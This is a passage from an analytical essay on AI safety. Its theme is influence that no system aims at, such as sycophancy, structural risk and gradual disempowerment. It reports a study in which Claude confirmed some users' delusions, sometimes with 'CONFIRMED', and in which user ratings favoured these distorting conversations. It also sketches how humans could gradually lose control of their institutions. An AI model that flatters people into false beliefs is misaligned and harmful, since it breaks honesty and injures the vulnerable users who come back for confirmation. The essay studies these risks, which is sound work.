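An unaimed tendency can also severely harm a few users while leaving most unharmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. In 0.048 percent of the conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some of these users ended relationships or sent angry messages because of it.

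Typically, a user already suspected something, such as that colleagues or an intelligence agency were following him. Claude rarely introduced the belief, but it agreed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built a more elaborate theory on its answer. This can happen without anyone wanting a delusion, because a habit of agreeing is enough, and training on users' approval can strengthen that habit. The same habit also leads a chatbot to confirm true beliefs, but many correct confirmations do not make up for convincing one person that his family is spying on him.

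Sharma and colleagues could not observe what these users would have believed without Claude, and some would have found encouragement elsewhere. Their figures therefore measure how often Claude took part in a delusion, which may be much more often than it caused one. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who later acted on a false belief without mentioning it.

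### Honest answers to dangerous questions

An answer can also do harm because it is true. Suppose ten million people ask an assistant how a common pesticide affects the body, and ten of them are planning a murder. If a clear answer raises each would-be murderer's chance of success from 1 to 11 percent, it causes one extra death on average. The assistant doesn't know who the ten are and would give the same answer whatever they did with it. The harm doesn't cancel out, because learning how a poison works rarely makes a poisoner less likely to succeed.

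The answer may also do good if doctors and farmers use it to treat or prevent accidental poisoning. If the murderers could easily find the information in a library, the assistant would add much less than ten percentage points to their chances. An operator can compare the total harm and good without knowing any particular user's intentions.

In this case the user steers, not the assistant. He chooses the victim, notices when something goes wrong and comes back with another question. An honest oracle can therefore help someone hit a very narrow target without having one of its own.

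### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described harm that may have no culprit. Analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes people's circumstances so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

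Railways may be a historical example of harm from influence that nobody aimed. Some scholars think that Europe's interlocking railway timetables contributed to the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate this, but if it is true, the railways did great harm while working as intended.

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, which requires each country to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one country find another's missiles and submarines, the second country may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. An AI system could contribute to a war fought without AI weapons by correctly answering a question about where a submarine is. Replacing one general with a calmer one might not do much to prevent such a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where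 asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

Existing incentives can also make an AI system more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned it off. They worried that an overly sensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

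The Uber case also shows a weakness in the idea of structural risk, because particular people decided to turn off the brakes. In a discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter described a large group of possible disasters between accident and misuse, which result from negligence rather than intent. Most real disasters probably involve a mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives. Structural risk is therefore more useful as a reminder to look at incentives than as a separate category of disaster, and it shouldn't excuse a company that knew about a danger and ignored it.

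### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. Companies, governments and cultural institutions replace people with AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply. As these institutions need people less, people lose the ability to keep them in line with human values. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for instance, has less reason to listen to them. This could happen even if every AI assistant did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could end in an existential catastrophe without any sudden advance in AI or any hostile system.

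Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process might begin with competition between people who use AI and people who don't, before AI systems compete with people directly. If AI makes its users more productive but shifts their work away from their own values, the shifted work may still outcompete the work of people who don't use AI. The writers who approved paragraphs more extreme than their own are a small example.

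*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Another objection is that people might notice what was happening and stop it while they still had power, perhaps on the advice of their AI assistants. The scenario works only if something prevents this. Competition might, since any company or country that slowed down alone could lose to those that didn't. That is plausible, but people have sometimes agreed to restrain competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention arms control and the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A tendency to exaggerate political opinions is also very weak evidence that people will lose control of their governments.

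### How unaimed influence acquires a direction

An accidental influence can become systematic if some outputs survive better than others. Suppose two assistants start with the same number of users. One happens to agree with people more and keeps 95 percent of its users each month, while the other keeps 90 percent. If neither gains new users, the more agreeable assistant will have 66 percent of the remaining users after one year and 79 percent after two. Neither assistant has changed or tried to keep anyone. But a developer planning a new product may copy the more successful one, and the text that its users share online may become training data for later models.

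Users' ratings could select for harm in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was lower for conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, which they often regretted. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore tend to remove only the harms that users notice.

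This pressure doesn't always affect a model's replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Using it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts didn't make harmful replies much more or less common.

People can also pass on a system's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. If developers train the next system on judgements like these, the bias can persist without anyone choosing it.

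Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an assistant that never adapts may still form an agent together with the market that selects it, even if nobody involved wants the result.

### Why unaimed harm is easier to correct

A system with an accidental slant is still much easier to deal with than one that steers, because it does not try to evade correction or behave better during a test. The program that calls the new tax unfair will also do so in a laboratory, where researchers can give it 10,000 sentences to complete, count the slanted answers and check whether a correction works.

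Telling the models to preserve the writer's position had no reliable effect in Röttger and colleagues' experiments. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when they had the models write several drafts and used a separate system to pick the one that best matched how strongly the writer's own text would have come across. Lack of variety may be easier to fix. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined research in which different language models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. They attribute much of the similarity to the answers all responding to the same prompt, and they found that better prompting reliably made answers more diverse.

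Unaimed influence also seldom produces a very specific outcome. A million slanted answers might change the result of a close election, but they are unlikely to bring about something that takes many coordinated steps.

These advantages are limited because corrections can be unpopular. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 59 percent of the time before Röttger and colleagues' correction, but only 49 percent of the time after it. A company that corrects a slant may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, so the selection that strengthened the slant can also undo the correction.

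Small effects on people are hard to measure even when a slant in the text is obvious. To detect a shift of half a percentage point in votes at twice the standard error, researchers would need about 80,000 people in each of two groups. They would also need a group that the AI had not influenced, which will be harder to find if nearly everyone uses similar assistants. Measurement also comes too late for harms that can't be undone, such as a death or a nuclear war.

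Unaimed harm can also concentrate on particular people. A chatbot that agrees with everyone does the most damage to users who already have dangerous beliefs, and those users may keep coming back for confirmation. Although the chatbot doesn't target them, they may suffer as much as if it did.

### The claim that survives

It is therefore false that only influence a system can aim matters for safety. The word-suggestion program can't predict its effect on an election, but a researcher with enough data could. A more defensible claim is that influence matters when someone whom developers could reasonably consult could foresee it, whether or not the system could. It is enough for that person to know that a million answers lean the same way, that 100 banks will fail together or that a few of ten million readers are poisoners, without predicting what will happen to any one user. This claim still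 excludes ordinary butterfly effects, because nobody can foresee their direction.

The outcomes a system can aim at still matter because they determine how much harm it could do if it tried, and which safeguards would work. A developer who finds that an assistant makes people more extreme should therefore check whether it still does so when moderate answers would win more approval.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for the revised claim. There are specific reasons both to expect it and to doubt it, so its possible harms don't cancel out the way a butterfly's do. But no experiment on individual users could settle how likely it is, and by the time the evidence was clear, people might have lost much of their power to respond.
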